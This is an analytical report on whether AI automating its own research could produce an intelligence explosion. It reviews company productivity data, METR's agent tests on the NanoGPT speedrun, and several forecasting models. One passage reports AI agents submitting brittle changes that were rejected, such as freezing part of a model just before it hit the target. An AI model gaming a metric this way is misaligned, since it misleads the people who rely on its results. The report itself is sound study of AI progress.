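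Money can speed up construction to some extent. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, includes adjustment costs, so the same amount of new computing power costs more if a developer wants it sooner. Even so, its default settings predicted economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls far too aggressive to be plausible. Epoch AI therefore added optional extensions during development to account for investors' uncertainty and the friction of moving workers between jobs, but these are off by default. The six-year singularity comes from a simpler calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, so it deserves at least as much suspicion.

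Political opposition also causes delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is about a ninth of the $768 billion that AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* estimates five large technology companies will invest in 2026 alone, so resistance has not yet reduced total investment much.

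### Running out of GDP

Even if builders could keep up, buyers might not be able to pay. Cunningham and colleagues mention Basil Halperin's argument, from forthcoming work, that AI developers could "run out of GDP" because productivity may not rise fast enough to support ever larger investments. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that US spending on AI computing power grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If the five companies' investment grew at that rate from its 2026 level, it would reach $61 trillion in 2031, nearly twice the size of today's US economy.

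Growth has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy much larger. AllianceBernstein, an asset manager, expects the companies' investment to reach only about $1.6 trillion in 2030, an average increase of 20% a year. Earlier warnings that such growth couldn't last had the arithmetic right but were little help in predicting when it would slow. Bruegel (2024), a European think tank, thought that AI hardware costs might exceed $1 trillion by the mid-2030s, but investment is on course to pass that level years sooner.

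Computing power can keep growing after spending reaches its limit, because chips keep getting better. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that raw computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, which suggests that each dollar bought about 25% more computing power every year (3 / 2.4 = 1.25). If AI investment has reached the largest share of the economy that people will accept, and the economy grows by 2.5% a year, purchases of computing power grow by 28% a year and double every 34 months. With an r of 0.7, efficiency would eventually double about every 14 months, roughly half as fast as today.

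That calculation assumes that AI speeds up neither chip design nor the economy. If it sped up both, the limit would rise with output, and the loops could continue. But they would then need a high y for the whole economy, not just for AI companies, because those companies could not keep taking a larger share of everyone else's spending. The economy's y would depend on how quickly AI became useful in construction, medicine and other work outside AI companies.

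## What AI research labour has added so far

AI companies already use a lot of AI labour in their own research, so their recent record is early evidence of how much extra labour adds. Most of the figures they publish measure how much each researcher produces. But an intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI improves, and researchers can become several times more productive while their company's models improve only slightly faster.

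### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detail. By May, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI.

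Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of quality, and expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold. Some of the extra output is also useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

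Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. This result depends on how much of the job is coding and how easily extra code can substitute for other work, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose coding has a weight of one-third and the amount of other work stays the same. If σ is 1, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If σ is 0.5, output rises by only 41%, and even unlimited code could not raise it by more than 50%. Code review by engineers, one form of this other work, has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

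Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, rates AI's role in research as well as coding on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

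Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast it gets done. Suppose Claude did its 26% at no cost and without supervision, but gave no help with the rest. The staff could then do 1.35 times as much (1/0.74) if research needs every task in a fixed proportion. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit would be about 2.2 times. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

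OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It had earlier reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing that goes to coding assistants. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, and it could still be small. A rise from 0.05% to 5%, for instance, would leave 95% of the computing power for other uses. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers, which is reasonable, since OpenAI could have used those chips for something else. However, computing power is an input to research, and OpenAI has not published a matching measure of output.

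### From a researcher's output to the pace of progress

A large gain in output per researcher shrinks at each step on the way to better models. Suppose the staff's fourfold estimate is correct, labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, σ is 1 and λ is 0.5. Suppose also that training efficiency was improving threefold a year before the uplift and that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Then:

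- output per researcher rises 4-fold
- research effort rises 4^(1/3), or about 1.6-fold
- algorithms improve 1.6^0.5, or about 1.26 times as fast
- the combined growth of efficiency and training compute is about 1.11 times as fast, because training compute accounts for more than half of it and grows no faster than before

If labour were the only research input and λ were 1, the last figure would be about 2.3. The same survey answer is therefore compatible with anything from a barely noticeable speedup to a doubling of the pace.

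Anthropic's assessment is in the lower part of that range. Benzinga reports in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) that the company's August Risk Report said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that the company did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is consistent with the staff's estimates, which concern their output on their own projects. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

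### Gains within the agents' reach

The calculation above treats AI as something that multiplies the output of human researchers. Agents working alone may follow a different pattern, in which they find many improvements quickly and then almost none. Tom Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a short robot in an orchard. It picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can never reach the high ones. People are slower, but they can reach the whole tree. In slightly different notation, the model is

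apples remaining = s · e^(−H−G) + (1 − s) · e^(−H)

where s is the share of apples within the robot's reach. H is the money spent on people, multiplied by the rate at which they find unpicked apples, and G is the same product for agents.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 30 of them within reach. For each unit of money spent, people find about 1% of the remaining apples, and agents find about 10% of the remaining apples within reach. The table shows how many apples each budget buys.

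| Budget | People only | Agents only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 30 | 26 | 29 | 34 |
| 50 | 39 | 30 | 46 |
| 100 | 63 | 30 | 67 |

The best mix spends the first 13.5 units on agents and everything after that on people. Those 13.5 units replace about 25 units of human work, whether the total budget is 30 or 100. Agents therefore bring a one-time jump, after which people continue at their old rate, and running twice as many agents does not produce a second jump. Jones's equation cannot reproduce this because it describes the state of technology with a single number, A. An algorithm that agents have already searched for improvements has the same A as an equally efficient one that only people have worked on.

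Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could match about a week of professional work on an already well-optimised algorithm, and in another that they could match about a month. One of their examples is an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who left an agent for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a combined gain of around 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, but he did not consider them novel research.

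Even if each generation of agents soon runs out of improvements, the generations together could still accelerate, because the improvements go into building agents with a longer reach. In Cunningham and Shetty's simplest version, progress sustains itself without further human input if

(improvements exposed by each extra point of reach) × (points of reach gained per improvement) > 1

If each point gained brings 2 new improvements within the agents' reach, and each improvement adds 0.6 points, every jump is 20% larger than the last. If each point brings only 1.5 improvements within reach, every jump is 10% smaller than the last, and a first jump of one point leads to at most ten points in total. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which cannot be inferred from how quickly they exhaust the improvements already within reach.

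Anthropic has some evidence that its models are getting better at choosing research directions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, which was released about five months earlier. This sample favoured the models because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

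### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR (2026) noted in April that the contest credits four recent records to AI agents. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of them, which saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time. People devised Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters, for the contest. It saved 21%, and several AI companies have since adopted it.

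In July, METR (2026) used the contest to measure what it calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. METR first estimated what improvements cost when people make them. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records, which together brought a speed-up of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised the model's estimates by 58% to match the contributors'. It settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

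METR then let six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had about $10,000 to spend over five days and could use 32 H100 chips. After METR reran the results to remove lucky measurements, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no gain. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, for the highest horizon. At METR's rate, $10,000 spent on people would have bought a gain of about 4%.

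The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the others as brittle, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, mostly different settings of the same few parameters. These results are roughly what the apple-picking model predicts, although the newer AI models kept finding small gains at a cost of several thousand dollars.

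The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement costs people. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, both leading models' horizons fall below $200, and if it costs $10,000, both rise above $9,000. METR thinks its setup wasted money, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the largest speed-up. The starting record already contained some improvements by agents, which left fewer for the tested models to find. METR tested agents only on their own, and people working with agents might achieve much more than either would alone.

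Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Dozens of people had already spent two years improving the NanoGPT record, which left much less room, and the best agent gained 1.5%.

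METR found almost no diminishing returns for the human contributors over the later part of the contest. A 1% improvement took about as much work when the record was near 1.5 minutes as when it was near 3 minutes. If speed doubles and the next 1% still takes the same amount of work, β is close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, when contributors could still import known techniques, each 1% had cost only about $200. The two contributors also said the remaining ideas were becoming harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

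The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power across all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. The agents spent most of their money on experiments. If a larger AI workforce kept working this way, it would run short of experimental compute much sooner than the same amount of human labour.

### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

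Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already contributes enough to AI research for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their condition is

r × (growth in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

One estimate is that AI capability rises by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). If the returns to research effort (r) are 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires research effort to double. For AI to drive that doubling, the 4.5 points must make it useful enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

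To estimate the actual figure, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI has since raised research effort fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the growth per point is

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

This is below the 15% threshold, so they conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun. However, the threshold depends on r, and published estimates of r vary widely.

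| r | Extra research effort needed per point | Total rise in research effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess engine) | 19% | 19-fold |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 14% | 10-fold |
| 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill, language models) | 8% | 3.7-fold |

The conclusion changes at an r of about 1.8. At the highest value of r in the table, a real fourfold rise in effort would already be enough.

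The rise was probably less than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues call that estimate very likely too high, citing a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold rise over 16 points is only about 4% per point, so r would have to exceed 3.5. They also point out that research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity, because labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third, even a fourfold gain in productivity adds only about 3% per point, and r would have to exceed 5. The comparison also mixes two models, since the staff were judging Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

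The same paper suggests another way to estimate the growth in effort per point, based on spending:

growth in research effort per point = γ × AI labour's share of research spending

Here γ converts the quality of AI researchers into an equivalent number of them. The paper estimates γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point improvement in quality is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. Even at the higher value, AI labour would have to make up at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. Companies do not publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The estimate of γ is weak because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

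Both methods suggest that the feedback has been too weak so far, but an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If research effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent growth would be 17% per point, which would be enough at r = 1. Nobody knows whether the gains came that late, but Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

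### Why an acceleration would be hard to see

A sharp upward turn in measured AI progress would be more direct evidence. Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up, but AI research labour is not the only possible cause. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the start of faster growth in its capabilities index to early 2024. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, a year later, so coding agents cannot explain why the faster growth began, though they may have helped to sustain it.

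AI labour could have added substantially to algorithmic progress without causing a visible sharp turn in the efficiency trend. Suppose research effort triples every year, efficiency also triples, λ is 0.5 and r is 1. If AI then doubled research effort overnight, efficiency would rise about 4.1-fold over the next year instead of threefold. Researchers could easily miss that gain, because existing estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Improvements also show up in public measurements only after a company has built them into a model and released it.

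*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, concluded that the available evidence, almost all of it released voluntarily by companies, was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Companies have published much more since, but mostly about code, tasks and time saved. Expenditure horizons could give an earlier signal than capability trends, because a company can measure them on its own research problems before it releases a model. They exist only as long as agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If agents outperformed people at every budget, their performance curves would never cross, and METR notes that if this were true throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

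## Forecasts of how fast and how far

Forecasters have to combine estimates of several parameters in one model to predict how fast AI would improve once it automated its own research, and where that improvement would stop. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is the most detailed attempt for software alone. Their simulation begins when AI systems take over all research at an AI company. It keeps the stock of chips fixed and assumes nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.

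### Four inputs

The simulation's inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research effort (r), the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and an exponent that sets how much progress speeds up as AI labour increases. This exponent is λ multiplied by labour's share of research effort, and its median is 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden used several rough methods to estimate the initial speed-up. The AI researchers they surveyed gave overall estimates that imply software would improve 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. Other researchers guessed that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which implies 21 times. A simple version of Jones's equation gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious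 median of 8, which is lower than all of these estimates.

Their median r of 1.2 starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. Then they lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines to design algorithms for. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for the easy improvements researchers will have used up by 2030. Most of these adjustments are judgements, and several are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

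The distance to the limits is harder still to estimate. Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 calculations, and suppose that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28. Training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, or anywhere from 100 to a million times, given the uncertainty. They then guess how far AI could improve on human learning:

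| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| far more data than a person can take in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| a larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| better data | 3 to 300 times |
| freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| gains like those that separate the ablest people from the rest | 3 to 10 times |
| a better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
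| direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 10^4 and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. The total range, including the gap between AI and human learning, is 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this range as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

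Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became 100 times more efficient in three years, but it found no examples of much larger gains, which is some reason to doubt a gain of 10^16. However, Epoch AI measured how efficiently developers can reproduce an old level of ability, and there may be more room to raise ability on a fixed budget. Ord points out that progress might also level off well before any ultimate limit, because neural networks are not the best possible design or the training data lack information about some subjects.

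### Running the simulation

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, on a measure that includes gains in ability as well as efficiency. An eightfold speed-up therefore shortens the first doubling to 11 days. After that,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling, so this acceleration cannot last.

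With every input at its median, r drops below 1 after about 15 doublings. Software is then improving about 10 times as fast as before automation, so the feedback loop has added only about 30% to the initial eightfold jump. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so eight software doublings equal one year of overall progress, and 35 equal a little over four years.

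When they drew each input at random from its range, they found a 57% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years. They round these figures to 60% and 20%. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months were 41% and 12%. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

The next table shows how much each input matters by giving the first year's progress when that input changes and the others stay at their medians.

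| Input | Range | Progress at the low end | Progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | 1.1 years | 6.6 years |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 years | 10.9 years |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 16 years | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Exponent on AI labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

The initial speed-up and r matter most. The exponent hardly matters at the median r, because the loop is then so close to balance that the pace of progress barely changes.

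The distance to the limits becomes important when r is high. At r = 3.6, software gets within one doubling of its limit in less than five months, and only a more distant limit would allow further progress. Davidson and Houlden consider every distance between 6 and 16 years of progress equally likely, so in 40% of their simulations the limit is too close for ten years of progress, whatever the other inputs. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a 10^30-fold gain in efficiency, or a new kind of AI that improves without such gains.

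Another version starts from today's AI, with the speed-up building over five years. It gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden think the chance is higher because this version uses a median r of 1.7 and puts the limits further away, since it starts before researchers have made the improvements that lead up to full automation.

### How much of this is judgement

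Critics object that the simulation looks far more rigorous than its inputs are. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that better data could make learning up to 300 times more efficient, but they don't explain why the figure couldn't be 3,000 or three million. The initial speed-up also depends partly on five people's guesses.

Davidson concedes that his estimate of the distance to the limits is especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair, but he argues that the evidence is still informative. Estimates of r are close enough to 1 that an acceleration might soon end, and ten years of progress would require a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, more than many technologies have ever achieved. He also argues that an explicit model is more useful than an unexplained guess, because critics can enter their own numbers.

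When he raised the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The 60% figure for three years is therefore fairly robust to errors about the limits, but the 20% figure for ten years is not. Both figures depend on the assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, is 1. A lower σ would make both outcomes less likely, and growth in the stock of chips, which the simulation leaves out, would make them more likely.

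### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues make a simpler projection, with a constant r and no limit on software. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI research, where r ranges from 1.2 to 1.9, and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software then makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and round up to nine doublings:

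4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This result depends on a λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, the pace would take about 44 months to rise tenfold. Software efficiency would double 24 times in that period, making software 17 million times as efficient, compared with about 500 times in the original calculation, so r would have to stay high for much longer.

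On the other hand, the projection leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate separately that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million AI researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. If they made progress eight times as fast from the start, the 17 months would shrink to about two, and the 44 months to five and a half.

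Chan and colleagues present the projection on the assumption that no other bottleneck emerges, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could push r below 1.

### Better judgement instead of more copies

Both of these models convert an AI researcher's greater ability into equivalent extra copies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, treats ability separately. Extra coding labour speeds up experiments, with a λ of about 0.5 for crowding and a σ of about 0.87 between labour and experimental compute. How much researchers learn from those experiments depends on their "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find.

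If labour and compute have equal weight, a company with 10,000 times as much coding labour would run experiments less than seven times as fast. Crowding would reduce the extra labour to the equivalent of a 100-fold increase, and the shortage of compute would reduce the gain further.

Better research taste makes every experiment more valuable without more chips or researchers. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model also assumes that AI taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute. An AI system ten standard deviations above the median researcher would get nearly 70 times as much out of each experiment.

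Better research taste could let an explosion get past both crowding and scarce compute, but only if the gains from taste continue far beyond the range of human ability. If AI taste stopped improving at the level of the best human researchers, the gain would be about fourfold. Epoch AI likewise notes that automation could speed up research by making each AI researcher more intelligent, not just by adding more.

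The AI Futures Project now expects AI to fully automate coding about three to five years later than its earlier AI 2027 models predicted, largely because it expects less help from AI before that point. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculated that their simulation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the typical AI 2027 scenario.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a less detailed model. In most of its 40 sample runs, AI systems do 99% of AI research by the early to mid-2030s. Software improves very fast in these runs, but more slowly than an exponential, so its percentage growth rate eventually falls. In the model, nearly complete automation therefore leads to rapid progress but not to self-sustaining acceleration.

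Surveyed forecasters have been more doubtful. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Davidson and Houlden's 60% assumes that AI has already automated all AI research, so the figures are not directly comparable. If the respondents accepted that 60% and thought that only full automation could cause such an acceleration, their answers would imply that the chance of full automation in time was about 33% for the experts and 13% for the superforecasters. Much of their doubt could therefore be about when automation will arrive rather than about diminishing returns.

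### What a fixed generation time rules out

In most of these forecasting models, AI researchers benefit from an improvement as soon as they discover it. In practice, developers often have to train a new AI model first. The length of this cycle of discovery and training, which Ord calls the generation time, determines whether growth to infinity is possible even in theory.

This example uses Jones's equation with λ = 0.5 and r = 1.4, and assumes that the AI workforce stays the same for three months while it prepares its successor. In the first three months, the workforce doubles software efficiency. The successor then works for another three months, and so on. The table compares this with the usual version of the equation, in which every improvement immediately enlarges the workforce.

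| Months since automation | Efficiency if improvements take effect at once | Efficiency with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 5.9 times | 4.3 times |
| 12 | 65 times | 25 times |
| 18 | 2,600 times | 220 times |
| 24 | 9 million times | 3,900 times |
| 27 | infinite | 24,000 times |

If each generation takes three months, nine generations fit into 27 months. Each multiplies efficiency by a finite amount, so the total gain is finite, however large the improvements become. The same would be true if each generation took a day. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the first generation doubles efficiency and the ninth multiplies it by about six.

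Efficiency can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit into the time before it, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, all of them fit into six months. Yudkowsky's engineers, who halved the time to their next doubling whenever their computers became twice as fast, followed this pattern. If the generations instead take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, the total time grows without limit. The first thousand take about 22 months and the first million about 43, and only finitely many fit before any given date.

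Ord proves that a second condition, that capability grows without limit over the generations, is enough to complete the explosion. The improvement in each generation can be small, and can even shrink, as long as it does not shrink too fast. Even a very large improvement per generation cannot make up for generation times that fall too slowly.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. AI systems can rewrite the software around a finished model in seconds, but they would soon run out of such improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Designing better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

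If the generation time has a minimum and each generation improves by the same percentage, growth speeds up at first and then settles into a fast exponential. With weekly generations that are each 10% better than the last, capability would grow about 140-fold a year. Ord finds this pattern plausible, with progress later slowing as it approaches a ceiling. But a minimum generation time does not by itself cap the speed of progress, because the improvement per generation could keep growing, as it does in the table.

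### How far developers could shorten training

Training a leading model takes about three months. Eth and Davidson argue in a Forethought report that developers could shorten training runs as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a developer can use the same computing power as before to train a better model, or train an equally good one in half the time.

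Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much retraining would slow progress. If software must double five times before the pace of research doubles, developers could use a sixth doubling to halve the length of training, so that research and training both become twice as fast. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling of the pace would take 20% more improvement. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two, so it slows the most extreme explosions most.

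This calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. The same research note also considers the case where automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. It starts with software that doubles about once a month and calculates how long the AI's capabilities would take to become infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With 30-day training runs at the start | With 100-day training runs at the start |
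|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long but never prevents it. Ord's result does not apply to these figures because the model updates the AI continuously instead of in separate generations. With a minimum generation time, none of these explosions would reach infinity, though they could still go far.

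Davidson and Houlden also ran their simulation with retraining, and their results hardly changed. This is not surprising in the median case, because the feedback loop adds only about 30% to the initial pace, so training runs would not have to become much shorter. But training time is already a problem at the initial pace. If software doubles every 11 days and training takes three months, researchers make about eight doublings' worth of improvements before a new model can use them all. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time, but they don't model it separately.

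Cutting training from three months to one day would use up between six and seven doublings of efficiency. That is a substantial share of the 35 doublings in the median first year, but most would remain for making AI more capable. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how far either approach can go.

The argument that training can become much shorter is therefore fairly strong, but training is only one part of developing each generation of AI. If preparing data, running experiments and testing the new model took one month out of four, even instant training would make development only four times as fast. AI systems could shorten those other stages too, but some experiments reveal a problem only after they have run for a while.

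Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Growth rates alone would not show whether capability was on course to become infinite in a finite time. If a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and this pattern continued, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but never become infinite. Progress could also be dangerous without becoming infinite or even continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.
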